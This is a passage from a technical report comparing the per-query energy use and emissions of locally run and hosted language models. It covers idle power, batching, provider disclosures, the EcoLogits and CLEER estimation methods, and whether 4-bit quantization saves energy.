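Cooling favours the local computer, which adds some heat to the office but needs no cooling plant of its own. The provider's penalty is small in the most efficient data centres, such as Google's, which average a PUE of 1.09. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* assumes 1.3 to 1.5 for data centres with GPU servers.

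### Energy use on single-user machines

The other half of the comparison is the energy a local model uses to answer one question at a time. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models, most with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, on a workstation with an RTX 4060 Ti, a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Each model answered 15 prompts three times. The prompts ranged from a question about the capital of France to a request for a short Python program, and none included documents. A sensor recorded the power drawn by the graphics card but not by the rest of the computer.

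| Model | Energy per prompt (Wh) | Energy per output token (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.23 | 2.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, with reasoning | 0.51 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, with reasoning | 1.00 | 1.94 |

At 2.4 joules per token, a 7-billion-parameter model on this card would use about 0.067 Wh for a 100-token answer. That is seven times what Delavande and colleagues measured for a batched request to Llama 3.1 8B, and nearly three times their figure for the batched 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison is loose because the questions and answer lengths differed. The H100 also processed longer prompts, which should have favoured the graphics card.

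Models that reason before they answer can use more energy than expected for their size. Qwen3.5 4B used four times as much energy per prompt with its reasoning mode on as with it off, though the energy per token hardly changed. A user who picks a small model to save energy may lose the saving by leaving this mode on.

Apple's Mac Studio is a common choice for running larger models on a desk. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) gives peak power of about 200 watts for the version with the M3 Ultra chip and 300 watts for the newer M5 Ultra. Adolf quotes decoding speeds from Apple's tables for Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters in 16-bit form. The M3 Ultra generated 12.46 tokens per second and the M5 Ultra 19.69. Dividing power by speed gives the energy per token:

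- M3 Ultra: 200 W ÷ 12.46 tokens per second ≈ 16 joules
- M5 Ultra: 300 W ÷ 19.69 tokens per second ≈ 15 joules

At 15 joules per token, a 500-token answer takes about 2 Wh. Both figures are upper limits because average power is lower than peak power, and Adolf expects 4-bit weights to cut the energy considerably. The speeds are close to what memory bandwidth allows. The M5 Ultra reads 1,200 GB per second, so it can read the model's 54 GB of weights at most 22 times a second, and with one user each read produces one token.

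Running a very large model this way uses even more energy. Apple needed four Mac Studios to generate 36 tokens per second with Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. If each machine drew its 300-watt peak, together they would use 33 joules per token, or 4.6 Wh for a 500-token answer.

The newer chip helps more with retrieval prompts. Apple reports that the M5 Ultra produces the first token up to 4.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra. At that speed and 1.5 times the power, it would use about a third of the energy to process the prompt. Tom's Hardware similarly found that a GB10 computer used less energy overall than an M4 Max Mac Studio on a long-context task, because it processed the prompt much faster, even though it generated tokens more slowly.

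A single-user machine can use nearly as little energy per question as a shared server, even without batching. The M1 laptop that Zerhoudi and colleagues tested used about 0.027 Wh per question, close to the 0.024 Wh of the batched 70-billion-parameter model on H100s. The laptop's prompts and answers were short, but many questions in a retrieval pipeline need nothing longer.

### Power between questions

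All these local figures cover only the time the machine spends answering. A workstation that keeps a model ready also uses electricity while it waits, and the SCI specification includes that electricity if the hardware is reserved for the system. The Boettiger Lab publishes two figures for each model. The "all-in" figure includes all the energy used while the model is loaded, and the "working" figure covers only the minutes when the model is busy.

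Zähl and colleagues measured 12 to 26 watts for the RTX 4060 Ti with a model loaded but idle. Suppose an analyst runs Qwen2.5 7B, which idled at about 20 watts, and asks it 20 questions a day. Each answer uses 0.23 Wh, and the idle energy depends on how long the model stays loaded.

| How long the model stays loaded | Idle energy per day (Wh) | Total energy per question (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a day | 480 | 24.2 |
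| An 8-hour working day | 160 | 8.2 |
| Five minutes after each question | 33 | 1.9 |
| Only while answering | 0 | 0.23, plus reloading |

If the model stays loaded 24 hours a day, idling uses about 100 times as much energy as answering questions. The workstation would have to answer more than 600 questions a day to use less energy per question than a hosted model that used 1 Wh. The table covers only the graphics card, and the rest of an idle workstation may draw more power than the card does. The last two rows assume that the analyst already has the computer on for other work, so they count only the time when the model is loaded.

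Some machines use less power when idle. Geerling, in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, measured less than 10 watts for an idle M3 Ultra. If it were left on all day to answer 20 questions, the idle power would still add as much as 12 Wh per question.

Unloading the model saves this energy but makes the next question slower. *Tandem* (2026) reports this trade-off for an AI agent on a phone. With the screen on, loading the model raised the phone's idle power from 0.48 to 0.89 watts. The app kept the model loaded for five minutes after each task, which used as much energy as 12 to 15 of the agent's text steps. Without this wait, the next task was delayed by nine seconds.

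Data-centre GPUs also draw extra power when a model is loaded but idle. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, analysed 18 days of production records from 14 H100s and ran experiments on four types of GPU. Keeping a model ready added 26 to 67 watts per GPU, and the model's size in memory made no measurable difference. The extra power came from the open software session, which kept the chip's clock at full speed. Changing one driver setting removed nearly all of it, with no measured delay on the H100. A provider can spread the remaining idle power over thousands of questions a day, while the analyst asks only 20.

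### Batching a small model

Defenders of small models can fairly reply that small models can be batched too. Comparing a batched large model with an unbatched small one mixes the effect of size with the effect of sharing. In the serving experiment, the batched Llama 3.1 8B used 0.0096 Wh per request and the batched 70B model used 0.024 Wh, or 2.5 times as much. The real ratio is probably higher, because the 70B figure looks low.

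An organisation can batch requests without a data centre. Fernandez and colleagues simulated real workloads on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and compared standard software with an optimised serving program that filled the card's memory with requests. The optimised program used 72% and 73% less energy on two sets of chat requests, and 38% less on coding requests, which had prompts of about 2,500 tokens and answers averaging 23. Retrieval pipelines also have long prompts and short answers, so the 38% saving may be the better guide.

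Finding enough requests is harder. Suppose 200 analysts share one server and each asks 20 questions in an eight-hour day, for a total of 500 questions an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds. Qwen2.5 7B took about seven seconds per answer on the RTX 4060 Ti, so on average about one request would be in progress at a time. To keep 32 in progress, the organisation would need more than 6,000 analysts. The 200 analysts would still share the server's idle power, and for light users that matters more than batching.

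Questions that can wait are much easier to batch. An organisation with a fixed list of questions, such as the 330 in *Climate Finance Bench*, could run them together overnight and then switch the machine off.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues give evidence that a small local model can use less energy than a much larger cloud model, even when only the cloud model batches requests. They simulated a system that sent each query to a local model if that model could handle it and to a large cloud model otherwise. This used 60% to 80% less energy than sending every query to the cloud, although the cloud server processed 16 requests at a time and the local measurements were for single queries. The queries were single-turn chat and reasoning questions without retrieved documents, and a busy provider may run batches larger than 16.

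The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much larger the hosted model is. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about nine requests per batch to match the weight traffic per request of an unbatched 8-billion-parameter model. The Boettiger Lab guesses that a commercial frontier model has 300 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, which means reading 300 GB per step. A local 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights reads about 4 GB. On equally efficient hardware, the frontier model would need 75 requests per batch to use as little energy per request on reading weights, and more in practice, because different requests activate different experts. It would also do almost 40 times as much arithmetic for each prompt token, and batching does not reduce that arithmetic.

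A large shared model is most likely to use less energy when it is only moderately larger than the local one, when answers are long compared with prompts, or when the local machine sits idle with its model loaded for most of the day. A small local model has the advantage when its owner can queue questions or unload the model between them, and when the alternative is a frontier model reading long documents. An organisation can also rent a small hosted model, which has few weights, runs in the provider's full batches, and leaves no idle workstation to power.

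## Estimating what a hosted query emits

Providers have published very little about the energy their models use. Google, OpenAI and Mistral each released a per-query figure in 2025, but as of September 2026 no AI company had disclosed how much energy one of its models uses compared with another, according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Anyone comparing a hosted model with a local one has to rely on a few averages and outside estimates. For GPT-4o alone, those estimates range from 0.3 Wh to 35 Wh for a short exchange.

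### Figures from providers

Google's figure is the best documented. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. This includes the AI chips, the servers' processors and memory (0.06 Wh), idle reserve machines (about 0.02 Wh) and data-centre overhead (about 0.02 Wh). It excludes training, the user's device and the network outside the data centre. The researchers also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which covers only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. The result for the same product therefore differs by a factor of 2.4 depending on what is counted.

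Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the average for one unnamed model. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. Elsworth and colleagues add that a small share of prompts, those with many tokens or sent to lightly used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. A retrieval prompt of 24,000 tokens is probably one of them.

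Google estimates that a median prompt emits 0.03 gCO2e. About 0.01 g of this comes mainly from making the hardware, and the rest comes from electricity. Google calculates the electricity emissions at 94 gCO2e/kWh, which credits it for buying clean power. At 345 gCO2e/kWh, which was the average for the grids that supply its data centres, the total would be about 0.09 g.

A Gemini figure from 2025 is also a weak check on estimates for the hosted models in *Climate Finance Bench*, because those models came out in May and June 2024. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because Google changed the models. That implies about 8 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024.

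OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He gave no method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure includes energy for idle machines or cooling, or how long the average query is.

The French AI company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model, carried out with the French environment agency and the consultancy Carbone 4. It estimates that a 400-token answer emits 1.14 g of CO2e. Unlike Google and OpenAI, Mistral stated the length of the answer, but it reported emissions in grams instead of energy in watt-hours. Its figure is 38 times Google's, and the published information doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model, the electricity supply or the accounting. In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison still considered Mistral's report the best data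 available, but he criticised it for not separating the energy used in training from the energy used to answer queries (Willison, 2026).

### Independent calculations for large models

For years the usual estimate was 3 Wh per query, which Vrettos and Klontzas also assumed for their hosted models. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, revised it to about 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o. The paper attributes the tenfold drop to better models and hardware, and to the older estimate having assumed too many tokens.

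Epoch AI's calculation is short enough to follow. It takes GPT-4o to have 100 billion active parameters and a typical answer to have 500 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the answer needs:

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations

Epoch AI allows 1,500 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and the building, and assumes the hardware runs at 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. One second at this power uses 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh. An H100 can perform almost 1,000 trillion operations per second at its peak, so the estimate implies that it works at about a tenth of its peak rate, which is a cautious assumption for a busy server. The number of active parameters is a guess, and the energy estimate rises in proportion to it.

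Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft used a more detailed model of a server in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. They estimated energy from the number of tokens an H100 server can generate per second under realistic load. The median was 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The median in the earlier preprint, *Energy Use of AI Inference*, was 0.34 Wh.

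According to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*, this median is based on three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra), not on GPT-4o or Claude. The standard query has a median answer of 300 tokens, and Oviedo and colleagues warn that retrieval-heavy work can use more energy. Microsoft also sells access to hosted models, which gives it an interest in a low figure, but others can scrutinize its method, which they cannot do with Altman's number.

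| Query | Figure | How obtained | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh; 0.03 g | Measured by Google | Undisclosed |
| Average ChatGPT query, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Typical GPT-4o query | 0.3 Wh | Calculated | 500 tokens |
| Open models above 200 billion parameters | 0.31 Wh | Calculated | 300 tokens |
| Mistral Large 2 in the Le Chat assistant | 1.14 g | Life-cycle assessment | 400 tokens |

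The four energy figures are close together, so about 0.3 Wh is a reasonable estimate for a short question to a large hosted model in 2025. The estimate is for chat, since none of the rows covers a prompt filled with retrieved documents.

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that well-known public estimates overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times because they ignore how providers run their servers. Elsworth and colleagues offer some direct evidence for this by comparing two sets of measurements for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. One gives about 580 prompts per kWh (1.7 Wh per prompt) and the other about 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt). Since measurements differ sixfold even for a model that anyone can download, estimates for a closed model are unlikely to be more certain.

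### How EcoLogits estimates a closed model

EcoLogits, the source of the hosted figures in *Climate Finance Bench*, is a free program from the French non-profit GenAI Impact, which also runs an online calculator. *EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes the program as a life-cycle assessment of a single request. It covers electricity and hardware manufacturing but excludes training, network traffic and the user's device. Rincé and Banse write that they have to make "educated guesses" about the number of parameters and the hardware for closed models.

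A research group at Haverford College in Pennsylvania uses a later version of the method in a browser extension. The group's *Methodology* gives the formulas and assumed values as of 2026. The steps below apply them to a 300-token answer from GPT-5.5.

1. **Guess the size of the model.** Haverford assumes 900 billion parameters, of which 300 billion are active for each token.
2. **Work out how many GPUs it needs.** At 16 bits per weight, plus 20% for other data, the model takes up 900 billion × 2 bytes × 1.2 = 2,160 GB. That fills 27 GPUs with 80 GB each, and rounding up to a power of two gives 32.
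3. **Estimate the GPUs' energy.** A formula fitted to measurements of open models gives about 0.00021 Wh per output token for each GPU, when 64 requests share a batch. For 32 GPUs and 300 tokens, this comes to 2.03 Wh.
4. **Add a share of the rest of the server.** Each server holds eight GPUs, and its other parts draw 1.2 kilowatts. Four servers working for 4.6 seconds, divided among 64 requests, add about 0.10 Wh.
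5. **Multiply by PUE.** Haverford uses values from 1.16 to 1.28 for Microsoft's data centres. With 1.2, the total is about 2.6 Wh.
6. **Convert to emissions.** At 349 gCO2e/kWh, 2.6 Wh is 0.89 g. EcoLogits itself would also add a share of the emissions from making the hardware.

(Haverford's printed formulas need two small repairs to give these results. The GPU count has to include the rounding to a power of two, and the fixed term in the energy formula has to apply to every token.)

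The result is more than eight times the median that Oviedo and colleagues found for answers of the same length. Much of that gap comes from the first two steps. If the provider stores the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, the model fits on 16 GPUs and the estimate halves to 1.3 Wh. If the model also has 100 billion active parameters, as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o, the estimate falls to about 0.6 Wh. Outsiders can't observe the precision of the weights or the number of active parameters.

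GenAI Impact bases its guesses about the sizes of GPT models on a leaked description of GPT-4, scaled for later versions, according to a copy of the calculator hosted by VACTN, a Vietnamese organisation. GenAI Impact's *Supplemental material*, a spreadsheet of the assumed architectures, opens with a warning that the data might be inaccurate.

Step 3 has a problem that does not depend on the guessed size. Haverford takes the speed of GPT-5.5 to be 65 tokens per second. If 64 requests each received tokens at that speed, the servers would generate 4,160 tokens per second, and each GPU would have to draw:

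0.00021 Wh × 3,600 × 4,160 ≈ 3,100 watts

An H100 draws at most 700 W, so either far fewer than 64 requests share the GPUs or the formula overstates the GPUs' energy use. If 64 requests did share 32 GPUs at that speed, the GPUs would use at most 0.45 Wh per answer, and the other steps would bring the total to about 0.65 Wh.

### The dispute over 35 watt-hours

Earlier versions of EcoLogits gave much higher values. In discussion 154 on the project's GitHub page, a user named cleophass reported in 2025 that the calculator returned up to 35.1 Wh for GPT-4o with 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens. A benchmark that accounts for batching and for how busy the GPUs are had estimated 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o prompt and 1.79 Wh for a long one. The highest EcoLogits value is more than 80 times the benchmark's short-prompt estimate.

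The high figure of 35.1 Wh seems wrong for a shared service, because it would require a whole cluster to serve one user at a time. Over 300 tokens, it works out to about 420 joules per token. One of the maintainers put GPT-4o's speed at 50 to 60 tokens per second. At that speed, a single user's answer would draw 21 to 25 kilowatts, as much as 30 to 36 H100s at full power.

The maintainers largely accepted the criticism. One replied to cleophass that the method "might overshoot energy consumption", mainly because the underlying benchmark was very different from a large production service. The maintainers planned a workshop that summer to revise the method.

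The maintainers had defended their numbers more firmly in discussion 148, where another user, samber, said the discrepancy bordered on misinformation. They answered that the low figures in the press all went back to Epoch AI, which had once received funding from OpenAI and had made many assumptions of its own. They objected that Epoch AI's calculation implied about 500 tokens per second, when users of the API saw 50 to 60.

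That objection compares two different speeds. Epoch AI's estimate implies that each GPU generates 500 tokens per second across all the requests it is serving, while one customer sees 50 to 60. If a GPU serves ten customers at 50 tokens per second each, both numbers are correct. The maintainers had a stronger case for asking providers to be more transparent. samber later took figures from Altman and others to suggest a roughly hundredfold overestimate, but acknowledged that nobody had said how large an "average" or "median" query was.

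EcoLogits added confidence intervals in version 0.6.0 and corrected how it selected its minimum and maximum values in 0.7.0, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of EcoLogits*. The notes show no overhaul of the method up to 0.8.2. The formulas that Haverford used in 2026 do include a batch size, and they limit the server's running time according to the speed that users observe. The estimate for a 300-token answer is now a few watt-hours, much closer to the other published figures but still well above most of them.

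EcoLogits has also had one partial success. Lucks (2025) notes in *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* that Mistral's figures fall within the calculator's range. This supports the energy formula more than the guesses about closed models, because Mistral had released the weights of Mistral Large 2 and its size was public. The range is also wide. Elsworth and colleagues got 1.83 to 6.95 Wh from the calculator for an answer of only 50 tokens. Co-founder Caroline Jean-Pierre told Lucks that the tool would change its estimates as soon as large companies disclosed real data.

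### What this means for *Climate Finance Bench*

Mankour and colleagues published their study in May 2025, at about the time of these discussions. They used EcoLogits' maximum for every query and call it a conservative upper bound. It is conservative if the aim is to avoid understating a hosted model's emissions, but it favours the local model in a comparison.

The margins in *Climate Finance Bench*, such as 7.18 ± 4.00 g for GPT-4o, do not correct for this. By the paper's formula, each margin is the standard deviation of the maximum estimates over a sample of queries, so it measures how much the upper bound varied between questions and leaves out the distance between EcoLogits' minimum and maximum. In the 50-token example from Elsworth and colleagues, the maximum was 3.8 times the minimum. If the same ratio held for GPT-4o in *Climate Finance Bench*, the minimum would be about 1.9 g, which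 is 2.7 times the 4-bit Llama's emissions instead of ten times. The paper does not state which version of EcoLogits it used, so it is unclear whether the later correction to the minimum and maximum would change its figures.

The hosted and local estimates may also use different emissions per kilowatt-hour. The local runs use 349 gCO2e/kWh. A snapshot of GenAI Impact's calculator shows 4.39 Wh and 2.68 g for one exchange, or 610 gCO2e/kWh, including hardware manufacture. If *Climate Finance Bench* used a similar factor, GPT-4o's 7.18 g corresponds to about 12 Wh per question. At 349 gCO2e/kWh, it would be almost 21 Wh. Both are far above the table's figures for chat. However, EcoLogits does not count the energy used to read the prompt, which lowers the estimate.

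Leaving PUE out of the local estimate matters less. Mankour and colleagues ran the models on Kaggle, which is hosted in Google's cloud, so Google's average PUE is a reasonable estimate and would add only 9% to the local figure. Choosing EcoLogits' maximum could have changed the ratio by several times that.

A discrepancy in the local figures is harder to explain. The worked example for the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B gives 0.50 kg for 330 questions, but the summary table gives 0.92 kg "including evaluation", meaning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each answer. Grading should not have added 0.42 kg, because the grader returned only one number per answer and EcoLogits calculates energy from the length of the output. The 4-bit Llama's entire total, which also includes evaluation, is less than that, at 0.23 kg.

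The example may describe a faster run than the one in the table. If 0.50 kg is the better figure, quantization reduced emissions by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 4. The comparison between hosted models and the 4-bit Llama would not change.

Replacing the EcoLogits figures with Google's would make the comparison unfair to the local model. The 4-bit Llama's 0.70 g corresponds to about 2 Wh per question, and the median Gemini prompt used 0.24 Wh, so the hosted model would appear to use an eighth as much energy. But the Llama's prompts could run to more than 24,000 tokens, while a typical chat prompt is probably a few sentences. Epoch AI raises its own estimate substantially when the input reaches 10,000 tokens. A fair test would send the same long prompts to both models, and none of the provider figures comes from prompts like these.

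### CLEER and the models of 2026

The newest attempt to fill the gap is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which the research and advisory company Sustainable AI Group released on 29 September 2026. Its main difference from EcoLogits is that it does not start from a leaked or guessed parameter count.

The group first measured more than 20 open models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. In over 2,400 test runs, it varied the hardware, the batching and how it split each model across chips. It then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance and used their measured power curves to estimate a range for the closed model's energy use. Google's Gemini models needed a separate procedure because they run on Google's own chips, whose power use outsiders can't measure. For these, the group adjusted Google's published figure for chip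 energy using the models' observed performance.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* applies the estimates to typical chat and coding sessions. It counts the chips, the rest of the server, idle capacity, cooling and the construction of hardware and buildings. By default, it assumes the carbon intensity of on-site gas generation, so its emissions figures are not comparable with Google's. It also assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so its ranking compares energy per token and understates how much energy models that write long answers use in practice.

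Sustainable AI Group reports these differences between models:

- For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold.
- The most capable tiers, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, use nearly four times as much energy on average as lightweight ones such as Haiku and Terra.
- In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy.
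- A model's release date has no meaningful relationship with its energy use.

The last result is compatible with the 33-fold improvement at Google because the two describe different things. Google tracked one product while replacing its underlying models, often with smaller ones. CLEER compares many models, and a new model can be larger than an old one even when the software and chips have improved. An organisation therefore can't assume that switching to the latest hosted model will save energy.

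Because of the fourfold difference between tiers, a customer who moves a retrieval pipeline from a provider's top model to its lightweight one may save about three quarters of the energy without buying any hardware. The customer has to test how many questions the lightweight model gets wrong. The saving disappears quickly if the pipeline becomes more elaborate. In CLEER's estimates, a typical agentic session, in which the model plans and uses tools over many steps, takes 27 times the energy of a typical chat session with the same model.

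CLEER's matching also has a weakness, because the speed at which a model returns tokens depends on the provider's choices as well as the model's size. A provider can pack many requests into each batch, which slows every answer but saves energy, or spread a large model over extra chips to make it faster. Two services with the same speed may therefore use very different amounts of energy. Sustainable AI Group deals with this partly by testing many configurations and partly by calibrating the results against providers' disclosures. The calibration is sensible, but it means that agreement between CLEER and those disclosures is not independent evidence for either.

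### Which gaps the ranges can settle

One view is that no ranking of hosted models is reliable until providers publish measurements for each model. Energy per token depends on how busy the servers are, and published benchmarks often reflect heavily used, well-tuned machines, as Uptime Institute's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) notes. Outside tests cannot show how full a provider's batches were at a given hour.

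Boris Gamazaychikov, the chief executive of Sustainable AI Group, does not really dispute this. He told Heatmap that if providers think the estimates are wrong, they can "come out and prove it with some actual data". The group calls CLEER a stopgap and says trustworthy measurements can replace its values one model at a time.

Until then, estimates with wide ranges can still establish large differences. If each of two estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of four. A 30-fold gap would remain at least 7.5-fold, but the fourfold gap between tiers might vanish in a particular case. Some errors also cancel in the ratio, because a mistake about cooling or idle capacity affects both models in the same way. This helps less when one model runs on a laptop, which has no cooling plant or reserve servers.

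For short questions to large hosted models, the middle half of the estimates by Oviedo and colleagues lies between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The M1 laptop tested by Zerhoudi and colleagues used 0.027 Wh per question, about a sixth of the lower end, so it very likely used less energy than a large hosted model would have. A workstation that keeps its model loaded all day for 20 questions uses about 24 Wh per question, or 40 times the upper end, so a hosted model almost certainly uses less. Qwen2.5 7B on a desktop graphics card uses 0.23 Wh per prompt, not counting the rest of the computer. This is within the hosted range, so published data can't establish whether it uses more or less energy than a hosted model.

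## Whether 4-bit quantization saves energy

The local model's emissions figure is also uncertain. *Climate Finance Bench* reports that 4-bit weights cut Llama 3.1 8B's emissions fourfold, from 2.79 g to 0.70 g per question, and much of the local model's advantage depends on that cut. In other measurements, 4-bit models use anywhere from just over half to twice the energy of their 16-bit versions. Much of this variation comes from the software that runs the model.

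### How weights become 4-bit numbers

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, while a model's weights are fractions with several digits. The simplest quantization method divides each weight by a common scale and rounds the result to a whole number, called a code. The software stores the codes and the scale, and multiplies each code by the scale when it needs the weights.

If the weights are 0.70, −0.33, 0.14 and 0.02, and the codes run from −7 to 7, the scale is the largest weight divided by the largest code, or 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

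| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 |

One large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. If the first weight were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30 and the third weight would round to zero. Quantization methods therefore split the weights into groups, typically of 32 to 128, and give each group its own scale. Smaller groups reduce the rounding error but require more scales. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

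Many 4-bit files keep some weights at higher precision. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, supports more than a dozen formats, and *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) tests 13 of them on Llama 3.1 8B. One of the most common, Q4_K_M, stores part of the model in 6 bits. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Q4_K_M file of Qwen3-30B-A3B that averages 4.88 bits per weight. The file is therefore about 30% of the size of the 16-bit version, instead of the 25% it would be at exactly 4 bits per weight.

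Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, explains how the best-known 4-bit methods try to reduce the rounding error:

- **NF4** changes the spacing of the 16 values. Most weights are close to zero, so NF4 puts more of its values there and fewer at the extremes. It is the recommended 4-bit format in bitsandbytes, the software library that Mankour and colleagues used.
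- **GPTQ** runs sample text through the model and rounds each layer's weights a few columns at a time. After each step, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to offset the error in the layer's output. This can take hours for a very large model.
- **AWQ** uses sample text to find the roughly 1% of channels (rows or columns of weights) that affect the output most. It enlarges those weights before rounding, so the rounding error is relatively smaller, and shrinks the matching inputs by the same factor.

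All three produce files of about the same size, but they differ in accuracy and in the code that runs those files. That code largely determines whether 4-bit quantization saves energy.

### The saving in theory

Reading fewer bytes during decode should take less time and energy. In *Pushing the Envelope of LLM Inference with Ultra-Low-Bit Quantized Models*, Georganas, Kalamkar and colleagues (2025) make this argument for models that serve one or a few users, where the data read is proportional to the number of bits per weight.

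However, the chip also has to read the key-value cache, which usually stays at 16 bits. The next table adds the caches to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, which take up 16 GB at 16 bits or 4 GB at 4 bits.

| Prompt (tokens) | Requests in batch | Data per step, 16-bit weights (GB) | Data per step, 4-bit weights (GB) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 16.25 | 4.25 | 3.8-fold |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24 | 12 | 2.0-fold |
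| 24,576 | 1 | 19 | 7 | 2.7-fold |
| 24,576 | 20 | 76 | 64 | 1.2-fold |

4-bit quantization gives close to a fourfold saving for a single short question. For a single question with 12 full chunks, the saving is at most 2.7-fold, and only in decode. Prefill is limited by calculation speed, and most 4-bit methods convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same. A pipeline that reads thousands of tokens and writes a few hundred may therefore gain little.

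### The cost of unpacking

Most GPUs cannot multiply a 4-bit code directly by a 16-bit number, so the software first has to separate the two codes packed into each byte, convert them to ordinary numbers and multiply them by the scale.

A simple program unpacks the 4-bit weights as a separate step. For each weight, it reads half a byte, writes the restored 16-bit weight to memory (2 bytes) and then reads it back for the multiplication (another 2 bytes). That is 4.5 bytes of memory traffic, compared with 2 bytes for a weight that was never compressed. A fused kernel (a kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU) unpacks the weights inside the chip just before multiplying them, so it reads only half a byte per weight from memory.

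Delavande and colleagues point out that running separate steps also leaves the GPU idle between kernels while the CPU prepares the next one, and that the GPU still draws power while idle. If a kernel finishes sooner because it has less to read, the GPU may just be idle for longer. GPUs also fetch memory in fixed blocks of 32 to 64 bytes, so 4-bit weights do not always reduce memory traffic in proportion to their size.

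Specialised kernels can avoid most of these losses. Georganas and colleagues at Intel wrote fused kernels that ran 2-bit models up to 7 times as fast as 16-bit ones on ordinary processors. On Intel GPUs, using the serving program vLLM, they reached 6.7 times. The theoretical limit is 8 times. They did not measure energy.

*FluxBin* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did report energy use, for a 2-bit kernel on the A100 that looks up precomputed sums instead of unpacking the weights. It was up to 5.9 times as fast as the 16-bit model and used as little as a tenth of the energy. The energy savings came partly from lower average GPU power, which fell from about 225 to 115 watts with a 13-billion-parameter model.

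These results show what the hardware allows, but an organisation that downloads a 4-bit model will usually run it with more general software. *BitLLM* (2026) reports that on phones, four existing programs ran 4-bit models 1.56 to 1.86 times as fast as 16-bit ones. With 8-bit weights, llama.cpp ran at only 0.75 times its 16-bit speed.

### The fourfold saving in *Climate Finance Bench*

Emissions fell from 2.79 g to 0.70 g, a factor of almost exactly 4, which is also the ratio of 16 bits to 4. But Llama's GPU memory use fell only from 16 GB to 6 GB, a factor of 2.7. Even if the whole run had sped up in proportion, the saving would have been 2.7-fold, so something else must account for the rest.

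The uncompressed model may have run out of GPU memory. Its weights alone fill the P100's 16 GB, and 12 full chunks would need about 3 GB more for the key-value cache. Software often handles such a shortage by keeping some weights in the computer's main memory and copying them to the GPU when needed, over a connection many times slower than the GPU's own memory. If that happened here, the 0.70 g could be right, but the 4-bit model's saving would come largely from fitting on the card and would have been smaller on a 24 GB card.

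Alternatively, Mankour and colleagues may have calculated the 4-bit figure from the uncompressed one using the ratio of bits. If so, the 4-bit model's true emissions are probably higher than 0.70 g. The paper gives a GPU running time for the uncompressed model but not for the 4-bit one. The researchers do acknowledge approximating the GPU energy of Mistral NeMo, another compressed model, from Llama's power draw.

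The figures allow a rough check. In the paper's worked example, the machine used 1.445 kWh in 4.70 hours, an average of about 307 watts. At that power, the 4-bit model's 2 Wh per question would last about 23 seconds. The P100 can perform at most about 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a full prompt needs:

24,576 tokens × 16 billion operations ≈ 393 trillion operations

Prefill alone would take at least 21 seconds, and software rarely gets close to a chip's peak speed. Either most prompts were well below the maximum length, or 0.70 g is too low. Shorter prompts would also need less cache, making a severe memory shortage less likely.

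The figure may still be correct. It is unclear whether the uncompressed model spilled into slower memory and whether anyone timed the 4-bit run. The researchers published the notebooks that run their pipelines, and the settings for loading the models, together with any saved running times, could answer both questions.

### Prefill and decode on data-centre GPUs

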